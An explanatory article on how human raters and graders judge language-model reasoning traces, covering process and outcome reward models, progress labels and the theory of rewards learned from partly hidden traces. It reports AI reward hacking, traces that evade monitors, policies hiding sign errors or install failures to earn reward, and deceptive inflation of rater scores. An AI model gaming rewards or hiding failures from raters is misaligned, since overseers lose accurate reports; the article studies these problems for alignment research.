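# Human feedback on AI reasoning: should raters see the whole chain of thought or only judge whether it is on track?

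## What raters are shown and what they are asked

In human feedback on AI reasoning, people called raters judge the text a language model writes on its way to an answer, and the model's developer uses their judgements to train or test it. A grader is a second model, or a program, that scores the text in a person's place. The developer has to decide what to show the rater or grader and what to ask. A rater might mark every line of the reasoning as sound or unsound, read only the opening and say whether the attempt is still on track, or see only the answer. Showing more isn't obviously better, because reading takes time and training a model on scores for any part of its text changes how it writes that part, sometimes in unwanted ways.

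### How a model writes its reasoning

A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. It computes a probability for every possible next token, given all the text so far. The software draws one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. The model is called a policy because it acts as a rule for choosing what to write next. Given a maths problem, a policy can go straight to the answer or write some working first. This working is called a reasoning trace or chain of thought.

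Reasoning models write long traces because their training encourages it. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a model whose early version earned equally weighted rewards for a correct answer and for wrapping its reasoning in tags that separated it from the answer. The trace contributes to the answer because its tokens become part of the text from which the model computes it. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, argue that on hard enough tasks, models with today's standard architecture have to use the trace as working memory, because they can carry out only so many computations in sequence before writing something down. They also warn that the trace leaves out some of the computation behind an answer.

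To judge a trace piece by piece, a rater needs pieces. Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, an influential OpenAI study, trained their model to start each step on a new line. Their picture of the rating interface contains a problem small enough to carry around. The denominator of a fraction is 7 less than 3 times the numerator, and the fraction equals 2/5. What is the numerator? Call it x. Then x/(3x − 7) = 2/5, and multiplying across gives 5x = 2(3x − 7). Here are three invented ways to go on from there:

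- Trace A: 5x = 2(3x − 7), then 5x = 6x − 14, then x = 14.
- Trace B: 5x = 2(3x − 7), then 5x = 6x + 14, then x = 14.
- Trace C: 5x = 2(3x − 7), then 5x = 6x − 7, then x = 7.

Trace A is right throughout (14/35 is 2/5). Trace B has a sign error in its second line, which would lead to x = −14, but a second sign error brings the answer back to 14. In trace C the 7 never gets doubled, but the last line follows from the wrong line above it.

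Traces like B occur in practice. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) includes one from a DeepMind model asked how many face masks a man uses every two days. The model got from 6 masks a day to the correct answer, 12, by stating that "there are 2 days in a day".

### From ratings to a changed policy

Training needs far more scores than people can supply, so developers usually fit a reward model, which is a model trained to predict ratings. Lambert, in *Reward Modeling*, a chapter of his textbook on human feedback, gives the most common recipe. Raters compare two responses to the same prompt. The reward model gives each response a number, r₁ and r₂, and the recipe assumes that

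P(rater prefers response 1) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂)).

Equal scores mean the rater is equally likely to pick either response, and a lead of 2 means the rater picks the higher-scored one about 88% of the time. Training adjusts the scores to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible. The probabilities depend only on the difference between scores, so adding 100 to every score doesn't change them.

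For reasoning tasks, developers more often label attempts one by one, using either outcome supervision, which is feedback on the final answer or the attempt as a whole, or process supervision, which is feedback on individual steps. In the version Lambert takes as standard, an outcome reward model learns from one label copied onto every token of the attempt. Every line of trace B therefore counts as correct, including the bad second line, and every line of trace C counts as incorrect, including the good first line. A process reward model learns from a label at the end of each step, so the second line is marked as the error in both B and C. Lightman and colleagues scored a solution by multiplying the predicted probabilities that each step is correct, so one doubtful step is enough to give the whole solution a low score.

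Reinforcement learning is the stage at which scores change the policy. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Yan and Hewitt, 2026) uses a version in which the policy generates a group of attempts at the same question and each attempt i receives a reward Rᵢ. The attempt's advantage is Aᵢ = Rᵢ − (average reward of the group). The update raises the probability of every token in the attempt if the advantage is positive and lowers it if the advantage is negative, in proportion to the advantage's size.

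Suppose traces A, B and C form one group and the reward is 1 for a final answer of 14. The rewards are 1, 1 and 0, the average is 2/3, and the advantages are +1/3, +1/3 and −2/3. The advantages sum to zero on the first line, which all three traces share, so training leaves it unchanged. B's incorrect line, 5x = 6x + 14, gets the same positive weight as the correct 5x = 6x − 14. If only attempts in which every step is valid are rewarded, the rewards become 1, 0 and 0, the advantages become +2/3, −1/3 and −1/3, and training makes B's error less likely as well as C's.

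The first of these rewards was based only on the answer but still changed the reasoning, because the update applies to every token the policy wrote, including the trace. Training therefore affects the trace even when whoever assigns the reward can't see it.

Reward hacking means scoring well on the reward without doing what the reward was meant to measure. Yan and Hewitt built deliberate cases of it. In one, the stated task was to write code that passes all the tests, but the reward went to code that passed some and failed others. Learned reward models make hacking easier, because a policy under heavy training can drift towards whatever the reward model overrates. *DeepSeek-R1* gives this as the reason for using no learned reward model on reasoning tasks, for outcomes or for steps. Trace B counts as hacking if the developer wanted a derivation that a student could follow, since it earned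 the full reward without supplying one, but not if the developer wanted only the number.

### The view and the question

The view is what the rater or grader sees. It can be the model's answer alone, the answer with a summary of the reasoning, a prefix (the reasoning trace up to some step, with the rest hidden or not yet written), the whole trace, or the whole trace next to a reference answer known to be correct. The question is the judgment the rater has to make: whether the answer is right, whether a particular step is valid, whether the attempt is still on track, or which of two attempts is better.

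What raters are shown and what they are asked are separate choices, but people confuse them because a question about steps seems to require showing all the steps. A rater can judge the second line of trace B after reading only two lines, and a rater who sees the whole trace may be asked only whether 14 is right. The table covers the combinations, assuming a careful rater. "On track" here means that nothing in the prefix is wrong, though the term can have other senses.

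| View | Is the answer right? | Is this step valid? | Still on track? | Which attempt is better? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | A and B yes, C no | No steps to judge | No prefix to judge | A and B tie, both beat C |
| Answer and summary | A and B yes, C no | Only for steps the summary reports | Only as far as the summary goes | A beats B if the summary reveals the slip |
| Prefix (two lines) | No answer yet | Line 2 valid in A, invalid in B and C | A yes, B and C no | A beats B and C |
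| Whole trace | A and B yes, C no | A valid throughout, B fails at lines 2 and 3, C at line 2 | A yes, B and C no from line 2 | A first, B against C debatable |
| Whole trace and reference answer | Same, by matching against 14 | Same, but the match may lull a reader of B | Same, with the ending known | Same, with a pull towards B over C |

The choice matters most for trace B. Raters who see only the answers cannot tell it from A. Showing only the first line doesn't help, because all three traces begin identically. With two lines, B and C both look bad, and raters cannot yet know that B will end at 14. Raters who see the whole trace do know, and could reasonably either mark the slip as an error or excuse it as a typo.

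The usual names for kinds of supervision specify what raters are asked but not what they are shown. Both early studies collected step labels, but their raters saw different things. Uesato and colleagues gave raters the problem, a reference solution and the model's whole trace, and asked them to identify the first major mistake. Lightman and colleagues gave raters the correct final answer but no reference solution, to avoid biasing them towards one path, and for most of the data ended the task at the first bad step. A reward model can also read more than was checked to produce its labels. In both studies, the outcome reward models read the whole trace, even where their labels came from checking the answer.

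It can be hard to tell whether a comparison varied only the kind of label or also what the labeler saw. In their smaller experiments, Lightman and colleagues trained reward models on identical sets of solutions with three kinds of label. A large process reward model supplied the first two, which were labels for each step and labels for whole solutions, so only the kind of label differed between them. The third kind came from checking final answers, so the information used to assign the label changed too.

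Small differences in the question also change the verdicts. The last line of trace C, x = 7, follows from the line above, so a rater who judges each inference by itself should pass it. Uesato and colleagues counted everything from the first major mistake onwards as incorrect. Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025) likewise counted any step derived from an earlier mistake as wrong in *Hard2Verify*, a collection of expert-marked olympiad solutions. Under the stopping rule that Lightman and colleagues adopted, the line would get no label.

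Standards of justification differ too. *LeanPRM* (2026) trains a grader to flag the first step that lacks justification. ProcessBench, the benchmark it reports on, counts a missing justification as an error only if it affects the validity of the solution. Across three checkpoints of one training run, the grader flagged a step earlier than the benchmark did 158, 236 and then 379 times. The *LeanPRM* team suspect that the labelling convention explains most of their gap on the benchmark, but they haven't tested this directly.

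Whether a step helps is a vaguer question than whether it is right, and graders seem to find it much harder to agree on. *PRO-Step* (2026), a study of models that search for documents before answering, compared one model's step labels with those of a stronger model. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the two models scored 0.82 for steps that stated an answer. They scored 0.12 for reasoning steps, where the grader had to decide whether the text added useful new information. The second figure is rough because reasoning steps made up only a tenth of the audit.

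Comparisons avoid the need for an absolute standard, but Lambert notes in *Preference Data* that the preferred response is often not correct, only better than the alternative. A rater comparing B with C, for example, has to pick between two faulty derivations. When raters see only the final answers of A and B, they have no basis for choosing, and if the rating scale has no midpoint, as some early ones didn't, the recorded preference is noise.

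### Information, reading cost and pressure

As trace B shows, raters can't penalise an error they don't see, which is one reason to show them more. Step labels also mark where a failed attempt went wrong. An outcome label marks only that it failed, so the reward model has to learn where errors occur from many examples. Lightman and colleagues credit this more precise feedback for the strong results of their process reward model.

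The extra information takes almost no time to read in a three-line trace, but real traces are longer. *Step-Tagging* (2025) counted the steps one mid-sized open model wrote per problem and found about 14 on grade-school maths, 95 on a harder set and 469 on the AIME, an American competition for strong school students. *The Shape of Overthinking* (Rezazadeh and Davoodi, 2026) examined 6,000 AIME traces from a smaller model and found a median length of 7,309 words for one year's problems and 9,288 for the next. At 250 words a minute, reading a trace of either length once takes about half an hour or more, without checking anything. Checking takes far longer. *Hard2Verify* took over 500 hours of human work, including reviews, for 1,860 steps in 200 solutions, or about 16 minutes a step, even though the solutions were tidy exam-style proofs written for a reader. *ReasoningFlow* (2026) used a model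 to check the logic of long traces, but still found it infeasible to supply all the earlier steps as context for each one.

Even raters who see the whole record may not find the same fault. For *LongRCA Bench* (2026), graduate students in computer science read the full histories of failed runs by AI agents, aided by model-written summaries, and looked for the step that caused the failure. When two students reviewed the same run, they named the same step 40.3% of the time, and in 38.1% of pairs their choices were more than 20 steps apart. They all had the same view and the same question, so the disagreement came from how difficult the histories were to read.

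Scoring also affects the text the model writes. OpenAI's *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* (2023) argues that rewarding good steps produces good reasoning, because process supervision directly trains the model to write reasoning people approve of. But that reasoning needn't be what produced the answer. If raters penalise the incorrect line 5x = 6x + 14, the policy may learn to expand brackets correctly, or it may learn to omit the line and go straight from 5x = 2(3x − 7) to x = 14, which gives a hurried rater nothing to object to.

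Korbak and colleagues argue that a trace no one has trained to look good may reveal an intention to misbehave, which a reader might catch. They expect that scoring traces directly could reduce monitorability, their term for how well this kind of checking works, though they allow that it might also make models reason more safely. They also describe a less obvious route. If raters see the trace while judging the answer, it can influence their preferences, and a reward model trained on those preferences carries that influence into later training even if it is never given a trace.

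Hiding the trace from raters doesn't make it trustworthy either. Yan and Hewitt rewarded only outputs. They varied whether the reward matched the stated task, but not what was shown or what kind of label was given. Models trained on the mismatched reward hacked it in 87% of attempts on average, against 5% for models trained on the matching reward. A model that read the traces flagged only 18% of the hacks. On a task with a word limit, the traces were mostly about staying under the limit, while the outputs were up to three times as long as allowed.

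## What "on track" can mean

So far "on track" has meant that nothing in the prefix is wrong, but researchers also use the phrase in other senses, sometimes several at once. For one analysis in *Beyond Model Scaling*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) asked a model whether partial traces were "on the correct track". To get a yes, a trace had to agree with a standard solution and be able to reach the correct answer later. But the heading for that option described a trace that already contained the right answer. The first two lines of trace A, 5x = 2(3x − 7) and 5x = 6x − 14, meet both conditions but don't fit the heading.

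The phrase can stand for at least four judgements:

- The prefix is valid so far if every step in it is true and follows from what came before.
- It is recoverable if some continuation reaches the right solution without withdrawing or contradicting any of its steps.
- It is promising to the degree V, the share of continuations by a given model that end in the correct answer.
- Its last step made progress if A is positive, where A = V after the step − V before it.

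Validity depends on what the model has already written, while recoverability depends on what could still happen. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) applies validity to whole prefixes, so once a prefix contains an error, every longer prefix that includes it is invalid too. In simple algebra, validity and recoverability usually go together, but not always. If trace A included the aside that 14 is a prime number, the prefix would be invalid, but the solution could continue unaffected. Conversely, every line of an induction proof may be true while the hypothesis is too weak to prove the next case, so the author has to go back and replace it.

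### Value and progress

In *Math-Shepherd*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) introduced the value label to get step labels without paying people to write them. They defined a step's quality as its potential to lead to the correct answer. To estimate it, they cut a solution off after the step, had a model called the completer write N endings, and compared each final answer with the known one. The soft label is the fraction of endings that reach the correct answer, which estimates V. The hard label is 1 if at least one ending does and 0 otherwise. They trained their reward model on hard labels from eight endings per step.

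This method needs problems with known answers, and it replaces reading time with computing time. In *Beyond the First Error*, Yang, He and colleagues (2025) used about 23,040 GPU hours to label nearly a million steps this way.

The progress label comes from *Rewarding Progress* (2024), in which Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues argue that V mixes up the quality of a step with the quality of the position it started from. In their example, a search explores several partial solutions and keeps only those with the highest V. It keeps a step that lowers the chance of success by 0.05 from a strong position and drops one that raises it by 0.20 from a weak position. The progress label is V after the step minus V before it, which removes the advantage of a strong starting position.

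The algebra problem shows how the four judgements differ. Suppose a model has written 5x = 2(3x − 7), and 8 of 10 continuations from there end at x = 14. The table gives invented results for several ways of continuing.

| What follows 5x = 2(3x − 7) | Valid so far? | Recoverable? | Correct endings out of 10 | V | A of the last step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | Yes | Yes | 8 | 0.8 | – |
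| "The denominator can't be zero, so x ≠ 7/3" | Yes | Yes | 8 | 0.8 | 0 |
| 5x = 6x − 14 | Yes | Yes | 10 | 1.0 | +0.2 |
| 5x = 6x + 14 | No | No | 3 | 0.3 | −0.5 |
| 5x = 6x + 14, then "Wait, 2 × (−7) is −14, so 5x = 6x − 14" | No | Yes | 10 | 1.0 | +0.7 |

The remark about the denominator is true but useless, so it is valid with A = 0. The sign error has A = 0.3 − 0.8 = −0.5, but the model can still reach the right answer after it. A model that goes on to x = −14 may check it, find that −14/−49 is 2/7, not 2/5, and go back to fix the line. It may also make a second sign error and reach 14 by luck, as trace B does. Both endings are included in the count of 3, and the hard label for the incorrect line is 1, the same as for the correct one.

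The estimate is also rough. With ten continuations, the standard error on the remark's A is about 0.18, so the remark might actually have helped or hurt a little.

V and A also depend on which model continues the solution. If a stronger model finished the problem correctly 10 times out of 10 from every row, each step would have A = 0, including the sign error. A model that always failed would give zeros as well. Setlur and colleagues therefore recommend measuring progress with a model other than the policy, one whose success rate differs noticeably between the policy's good and bad steps. Using the policy's own A would add nothing, because it produces the same training update as outcome rewards alone.

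This dependence affects the labels in practice. Yang and colleagues had two completers of similar size label the steps of 1,000 solutions, using the same hard-label rule. They agreed on 79% of the steps, and on a smaller share in longer solutions.

### How well the labels agree

In *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) on Alibaba's Qwen team compared reward models trained on three kinds of step label: hard labels from continuations, verdicts from a model judge, and human verdicts. They tested each reward model on ProcessBench and best-of-8 selection. In ProcessBench, the reward model has to identify the first wrong step in a solution or report that there is none, and its score is the harmonic mean of its accuracy on flawed solutions and its accuracy on sound ones. In best-of-8, it picks one of eight solutions and scores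 if that solution has the right final answer.

| Source of the step labels | Labelled solutions | Finding the first error | Best-of-8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continuations | 860,000 | 40.1 | 65.9 |
| Model judge | 860,000 | 46.5 | 65.3 |
| People | 264,000 | 56.5 | 64.9 |

The order reverses between the two tests. The best-of-8 differences are small, and taking the most common of the eight answers did better than all three, at 66.2. The gap in finding errors is much larger. The continuation and judge labels covered the same solutions, so that comparison changed the labels but not what the reward model was shown. The human labels covered fewer and different solutions, so comparisons with them are less controlled, though having less data is unlikely to explain their higher score.

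Zhang and colleagues attribute the reversal to the difference between value and correctness. Best-of-8 checks only the answer, so it can favour a reward model that predicts answers but overlooks bad steps. They also tested reward models on solutions that, like trace B, have a correct answer but a faulty step. A reward model trained on the original *Math-Shepherd* labels found the error in 3.8% of these on average, compared with 38.2% for one trained on the human labels.

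The labels from continuations and from the judge put the error in the same place in only about 40% of the 860,000 solutions. A model trained on only those solutions found errors about as well as one trained on all the judge's labels, so agreement between two flawed methods seems to be a useful sign that a label is right.

The meaning of a label also affects how to combine step scores. Lightman and colleagues multiplied them, which makes sense if each score is the probability that a step is valid. But if the solution in the second row of the table continues with the correct line 5x = 6x − 14, its successive values might be 0.8, 0.8 and 1.0. Their product is 0.64, but it would be 0.8 without the harmless remark, so multiplying penalizes the solution for including it. The last value, 1.0, already reflects everything before it. Consistent with this, Zhang and colleagues got better best-of-8 results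 from the last score when the reward model had learned from continuations, and from the product or the minimum when it had learned from human or judge labels.

Xie, Xu and colleagues (2026) made a more direct comparison in *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning*. They generated hard labels for steps from PRM800K, the dataset Lightman and colleagues released, and compared them with the human labels for the same steps. Depending on the completer, 61% to 67% of the labels matched. Stronger completers didn't help. Labels from a general model with 32 billion parameters matched 63.1% of the time, while those from a maths model with 1.5 billion matched 65.5%.

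Mismatches arise when a completer repairs a wrong step, making it look right, or botches the ending after a right step, making it look wrong. To deal with the first problem, Xie and colleagues had another model read the successful endings and discard any that explicitly corrected the step. Agreement with the human labels rose to between 67% and 71%. The filtered label is close to an estimate of recoverability, since it is positive only if some continuation succeeds without explicitly correcting the step. It still marks a right step as wrong when the completer can't finish the solution from there.

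Whether these mismatches count as noise depends on what the label is for. Xie and colleagues argue that correctness is a property of the step itself and shouldn't vary with the completer. Setlur and colleagues want step rewards to increase the number of correct final answers, and point out that a model may have to write trivial, repetitive or even incorrect steps before it finds a correct answer. Both positions are reasonable, but they require different labels. A developer who wants derivations that a student can follow needs labels that measure validity, while one who wants only answers may do better with labels that measure progress.

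One compromise is to ask raters two questions, one about a step's correctness and one about its value, instead of a single question about whether it is on track. The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) divides step labels into these two types and groups progress with value. It describes two reward models, BiRM and DuaShepherd, that each predict correctness and value separately.

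However, people can't run continuations in their heads, and the text may not contain enough to judge progress. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026) give an example from a geometry trace in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*. One step flags a possible error in the problem setup to be checked, and a later step flags a possible error in the coordinates of one point. The two steps read much alike. The first didn't change the model's chance of reaching its final answer, which was correct. The second uncovered a sign error and raised that chance from about 52% to 94%.

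Du and colleagues tested how well model judges could pick out, from the text alone, the steps in a reasoning trace that shifted the chance of reaching the trace's own final answer by more than 0.1. They measured these shifts by sampling 50 continuations after every step. In the main experiment, on traces from a small model, under 2% of steps qualified. The best judge without special training scored about a ninth of the maximum score that sampling noise would allow.

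Training helped unevenly. Trained judges reached about half of the achievable score on traces with wrong answers, but only 10% to 20% of it on traces with correct answers. Judging progress towards the correct answer, rather than the model's own answer, was even harder. The experiment didn't include human raters, who might do better, but the results fit with how poorly the graders in *PRO-Step* agreed on whether a reasoning step was useful.

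A necessary step can also show little progress. Du and colleagues describe a model evaluating a logical expression. The model has to work out each part, but if it can do so reliably from any point, every step has A = 0. A rater asked whether a step "helped" might say yes because the solution needs it, even though its measured progress is zero.

### Errors that the model later withdraws

Most step labels used in training record only the first error. In *Efficient Process Reward Model Training via Active Learning* (2025), each step gets a 1 until the first error, which gets a 0. Later steps get no label because correctness is hard to define after an error. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) follows the same convention for the same reason.

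The convention suits short solutions, where a model that makes a mistake usually builds on it until the end. Reasoning models often go back and correct a mistake, as the model does with 5x = 6x + 14 in the last row of the table. A first-error label stops at the mistake, so a reward model gets no signal that the correction was good. If everything after the mistake counts as wrong, the correction gets the same label as the error it fixed. In a trace with hundreds of steps, one early mistake would leave most of the trace unlabelled or mislabelled.

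Yang and colleagues checked whether this affects existing reward models. They collected two sets of solutions, all with correct answers. In one set every step was right, and in the other the model had made errors and corrected them. They measured how often three open reward models accepted the solutions as correct. The best model accepted 98% of the first set and 88% of the second. For the other two, the acceptance rate fell from 93% to 59% and from 79% to 27%.

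Some of that drop reflects the question the reward models were trained to answer. A reward model trained to detect any error works correctly when it detects one in the second set. The low score becomes a problem when a developer uses it to choose between solutions, because a careful solution that corrects an earlier error can then rank below one that includes no checks.

Yang and colleagues propose two rules for labelling such traces. A step is wrong if it builds on an earlier error without correcting it or trying something new, which they call error propagation. A step is right if it corrects the error or starts a new approach that is free of errors. This ends the error's effect, which they call error cessation.

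Under these rules, the last line of trace C, x = 7, is wrong because it depends on the wrong line above it. In the table's last row, 5x = 6x + 14 stays wrong and the correction is right. It seems sensible for human raters to apply the same rules. A rater who can see the whole trace may be tempted to excuse an error because the model fixed it later, but that would repeat the mistake that Xie and colleagues found in continuation labels, which credit a wrong step when its later correction succeeds. Raters who see only the prefix don't face this temptation, and they can judge the error and the correction as they reach each one, without seeing the rest of the trace.

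A tentative step such as "Suppose x = 7" is only an assumption, so it isn't an error if the model later tests and rejects it. A rater should mark it wrong only if later steps use it as an established fact.

Raters also have to check whether an apparent correction fixes the error. In one trace that Yang and colleagues reprint, point C lies on a 120° arc with ends A and B. The model gives angle ACB as 60°, writes "Wait, no", reconsiders, and returns to 60°. The angle is 120°, half of the remaining 240° arc, so the model was right to reconsider but repeated its error. Under the propagation rule, the reconsideration is also wrong, even though it looks like self-correction.

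There is modest evidence that labels after the first error improve a reward model. Yang and colleagues trained one version on all the step labels and another on the same solutions cut off at the first error, so only the extent of the labelling differed. Each version then picked the best of several solutions to each problem. On 500 maths problems, the full labels raised accuracy by between 0.2 and 2.2 percentage points, depending on the number of solutions. On the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME, the gain was one or two problems. When the truncated version was trained on extra solutions to make up for the missing labels, it matched or slightly beat the fully labelled version in several of the comparisons on the 500 problems.

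OpenAI's o1, a reasoning model, produced the labels by applying the two rules. Human checkers accepted 96.3% of its verdicts on a test set, compared with 66.8% for GPT-4o, a model without o1's training in long reasoning. The checkers read the model's explanation along with its verdict, which may have made them more likely to agree.

### Feedback while the model is still writing

A judgement about a prefix can also steer the model before it finishes. Think-with-Me, a system by Wang, Hu and colleagues, pauses the model when it writes a word such as "wait", which often marks the start of a check or a new approach. A person or a model grader then reads the question and the trace so far, without a reference solution, and judges whether the reasoning is rational and complete. Reasoning is rational if it is logically sound, fits known facts and uses a workable method, and complete if it has reached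 an answer in the required form.

The two answers give four possible statuses, and the system turns each into feedback that tells the model to continue, stop, redirect its reasoning or refine it. The first line of trace A is rational but incomplete, and the whole trace is rational and complete. The whole of trace B is complete but irrational. A plain on-track rating has no equivalent for that status and would have to count B as either a success or a failure.

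Five computer science graduate students gave the human feedback. On 90 attempts at 2024 AIME problems, the model they guided got 61.6% right, against 44.4% for the original model, and its traces were less than half as long. Feedback from a model grader led to slightly higher accuracy, at 65.6%. Per attempt, the students gave feedback about four times and spent 27 seconds on it in total, or roughly seven seconds each time. That is long enough to judge whether the model has finished or is going in circles, but probably too short to check every line of AIME-level algebra.

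Part of the gain comes from training, because Wang and colleagues also trained the guided model to respond to the feedback. Without that training, a model receiving feedback from the grader scored 33.8% on the AIME, below the 40% it scored with no feedback.

They also tried having the grader, with the same view, report only whether the reasoning was complete, and the model either stopped or carried on. Accuracy on the AIME fell from 73.9% to 44.1%, and on 500 easier problems from 90.6% to 81.6%. Part of the drop could be because the model was less used to the simpler messages. But this version also had no message for an error, so a model that had just mistakenly written 5x = 6x + 14 would be told only that its reasoning was incomplete and that it should keep going.

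## Theory of rewards learned from a partly hidden trace

The last comparison changed what the grader reported but not what it saw. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses the reverse case, in which the rater always reports which of two attempts is better but sees only part of each. The paper is mathematical, with small simulations, and its main examples come from software installation. Its analysis applies to reasoning if the hidden part of the attempt is the trace.

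### What training learns from a limited view

Write s for everything that happens in an attempt, including the trace, and O(s) for the part the rater sees. The return G(s) is how much the rater would value the attempt after learning all of s. The rater has to guess at whatever O(s) leaves out. The belief B(s′ | O(s)) is the probability the rater gives to each course of events s′ that could lie behind the view. The rater's score for the attempt is its expected return under this belief:

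G_obs(s) = Σ B(s′ | O(s)) × G(s′), added up over every possible s′.

Raters choose between attempts according to the formula in Lambert's recipe, with these expected returns as the scores. The formula is reversible, so a developer with unlimited comparisons could calculate the differences between scores from how often raters pick each attempt. If raters see everything, the recovered scores equal the true returns up to a constant, which doesn't affect which policy is best. If they see only part and the developer ignores this, training maximises J_obs, the average of G_obs, instead of J, the average of G.

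Real raters don't compute expected values, and their mistakes don't follow a single formula. Lang and colleagues call their assumption optimistic because they expect problems in practice to be at least as bad as the ones they derive from it.

In a hypothetical case, a rater values a right answer reached by sound reasoning at 1, a right answer reached by unsound reasoning at 0.2, and an honest admission of failure at 0.4. The rater sees only answers and believes that 90% of right ones are sound. Every right answer then scores 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.92, including those reached by unsound reasoning, which the rater values at only 0.2.

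| Attempt | True return G | Score G_obs | Overestimate | Underestimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right answer, sound reasoning | 1 | 0.92 | 0 | 0.08 |
| Right answer, unsound reasoning | 0.2 | 0.92 | 0.72 | 0 |
| Honest admission of failure | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 | 0 |

When the policy can't solve a problem soundly, the rater would prefer it to admit this, but training gives an unsound right answer a reward of 0.92 and an admission 0.4. If the rater believes that a share b of right answers are sound, each right answer scores 0.2 + 0.8b. An admission therefore scores higher only if the rater believes that fewer than 25% of right answers are sound.

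But training with such a suspicious rater would teach the policy to give up on problems it can solve. At b = 10%, every right answer scores 0.28, including the sound ones, while an admission still scores 0.4.

### Why the trained policy looks better than it is, or pays to look good

Lang and colleagues call the table's last two columns the overestimation error and the underestimation error. The first is G_obs − G when that is positive, the second is G − G_obs when that is positive, and each is otherwise zero. They average both errors over a policy's attempts and define two failures by comparison with the policy that is best by the true return:

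- Deceptive inflation means that the trained policy has a higher average overestimation error and a higher J_obs.
- Overjustification means that it has a lower average underestimation error and a lower J.

In an interview with Filan (2024), *RLHF Problems with Scott Emmons*, Emmons, who co-wrote the paper, illustrates inflating and overjustifying with the example of a child told to clean the house. The child inflates by sweeping debris under the couch, and overjustifies by taking a detour through the living room so that the parents see the broom. The detour tells the parents something true, but it slows the cleaning and interrupts their television.

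The paper's main result, Theorem 4.5, assumes that the same events always look the same to the rater. If training finds a policy that maximizes J_obs but not J, and the policy that maximizes J doesn't maximize J_obs, then the trained policy must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both.

The proof starts with a single attempt, where G_obs − G equals the overestimation error minus the underestimation error because one of the two is always zero. Averaged over attempts, J_obs − J therefore equals the average overestimate minus the average underestimate. The trained policy has a higher J_obs and a lower J than the best policy, so its J_obs − J is larger, which requires a higher average overestimate or a lower average underestimate. A higher average overestimate together with the higher J_obs is deceptive inflation, and a lower average underestimate together with the lower J is overjustification.

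On the problem the policy can't solve soundly, the gap is 0 for an admission and 0.72 for an unsound answer, of which 0.52 is apparent gain and 0.2 is true loss. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games*, restate the result as an inequality in which the trained policy's extra evaluation error must be at least as large as the true return it gives up.

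The definition of deceptive inflation doesn't require the policy to intend anything. Emmons tells Filan that it leaves out what goes on inside the system on purpose, and that it covers behaviour that training finds by trial and error. The definition also depends on a comparison with the best policy. If that policy would mislead raters just as much, the trained policy's misleading behaviour doesn't count.

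Overjustification can occur in reasoning too. Suppose the policy can attach a full check that proves its reasoning sound, and having to read it takes 0.1 off the attempt's value to the rater. The attempt's value and its score are then both 0.9. An unexplained right answer scores less than that whenever b is below 87.5%, so a rater with b = 80% trains the policy to attach the check every time, even though the rater would prefer a sound answer without it. Emmons accepts Filan's description of this loss as a tax on caution. He also sees a benefit, because the same training that rewards deception gives the policy a reason to inform raters about what it does well.

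The policy that gives up on solvable problems also meets the definition of overjustification, even though it offers no justification. Its underestimation error falls from 0.72 to 0, and its return falls from 1 to 0.4.

The rater in the first case may be right about the 90%. Suppose the policy can solve nine in ten problems soundly but can reach the right answer to the tenth only by unsound reasoning. If it always answers, exactly 90% of its right answers are sound, and the average return and the average score are both 0.92. Admitting failure on the tenth problem would raise the average return to 0.94 but lower the average score to about 0.87, so training doesn't favour it. The rater's belief is accurate overall but doesn't help the rater identify which answers are unsound.

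Lang and colleagues prove that J_obs equals J for a rater who knows the exact policy and reasons perfectly from that knowledge, a case they call unrealistic. Such a rater would revise their belief for each policy considered. Right answers from the policy that admits failure would score 1, because all of them are sound, and that policy would score higher overall, 0.94 to 0.92. Actual raters score single attempts while the policy is still changing. Filan points out that raters' beliefs also affect what the policy becomes, which makes it hard to hold a belief that matches the resulting policy. A suspicious rater may produce a policy that overjustifies, and a trusting rater may produce one that deceives.

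### Two examples with a terminal log

In the paper's first main example, an agent installs graphics drivers and may then try to install CUDA, Nvidia's software for running general computations on graphics cards. The rater sees only a log. The drivers are worth 1, a successful CUDA installation adds 10 and a failed one subtracts 5. The agent can run the installation with a setting that discards error messages, which makes a failed attempt look exactly like no attempt. Hiding a failure this way reduces the outcome's value to the rater by a further r.

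Let h be the probability the rater assigns to a hidden failure when the log ends after the drivers. An open failure lowers the score by 5, while a hidden one lowers it by h(5 + r) on average. Hiding a failure therefore gives a higher expected score whenever h is below 5/(5 + r). With r = 1, the rater would have to be more than 83% sure that the agent had hidden a failure to remove the incentive to hide it.

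If CUDA has less than a one in three chance of installing, the agent should stop after installing the drivers, but training never selects that policy as long as success is possible. Attempting the installation with errors hidden produces either a visible success or the same log as stopping, so it always scores higher on average than stopping. If the rater is very suspicious, the policy instead attempts the installation with errors visible, even though it will probably fail, only because stopping would look like a cover-up. When the chance of success is 10%, making this attempt instead of stopping lowers the expected return from 1 to −2.5.

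The second example reverses the logging. The agent installs Python and may then install NumPy, a numerical library. A successful installation prints nothing unless the agent asks for a long report, which the rater doesn't want. Installing NumPy quietly is best, but skipping it scores higher with the rater because it produces the same silence with no risk of a visible error. With a 50% chance of success and a penalty of 1 for the long report, a rater who assigns silent success a probability above 30% trains the agent to skip NumPy. A less trusting rater trains it to install NumPy with the long report. In simulations, the agent's behaviour switched exactly where the formula predicted in the CUDA example, and matched the prediction with four exceptions in the NumPy example.

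### Correcting for what raters can't see

A developer who knows what raters see and believe could take this into account when learning the reward. Theorem 5.2 describes how much the developer could then learn from the raters' choices. Another return function leads to the same choices if it differs from G only by a constant and a function G′ that averages to zero under the rater's belief for every possible view. G′ must also be a sum of rewards for individual states. Lang and colleagues call the set of such functions the ambiguity, and collecting more comparisons cannot reduce it.

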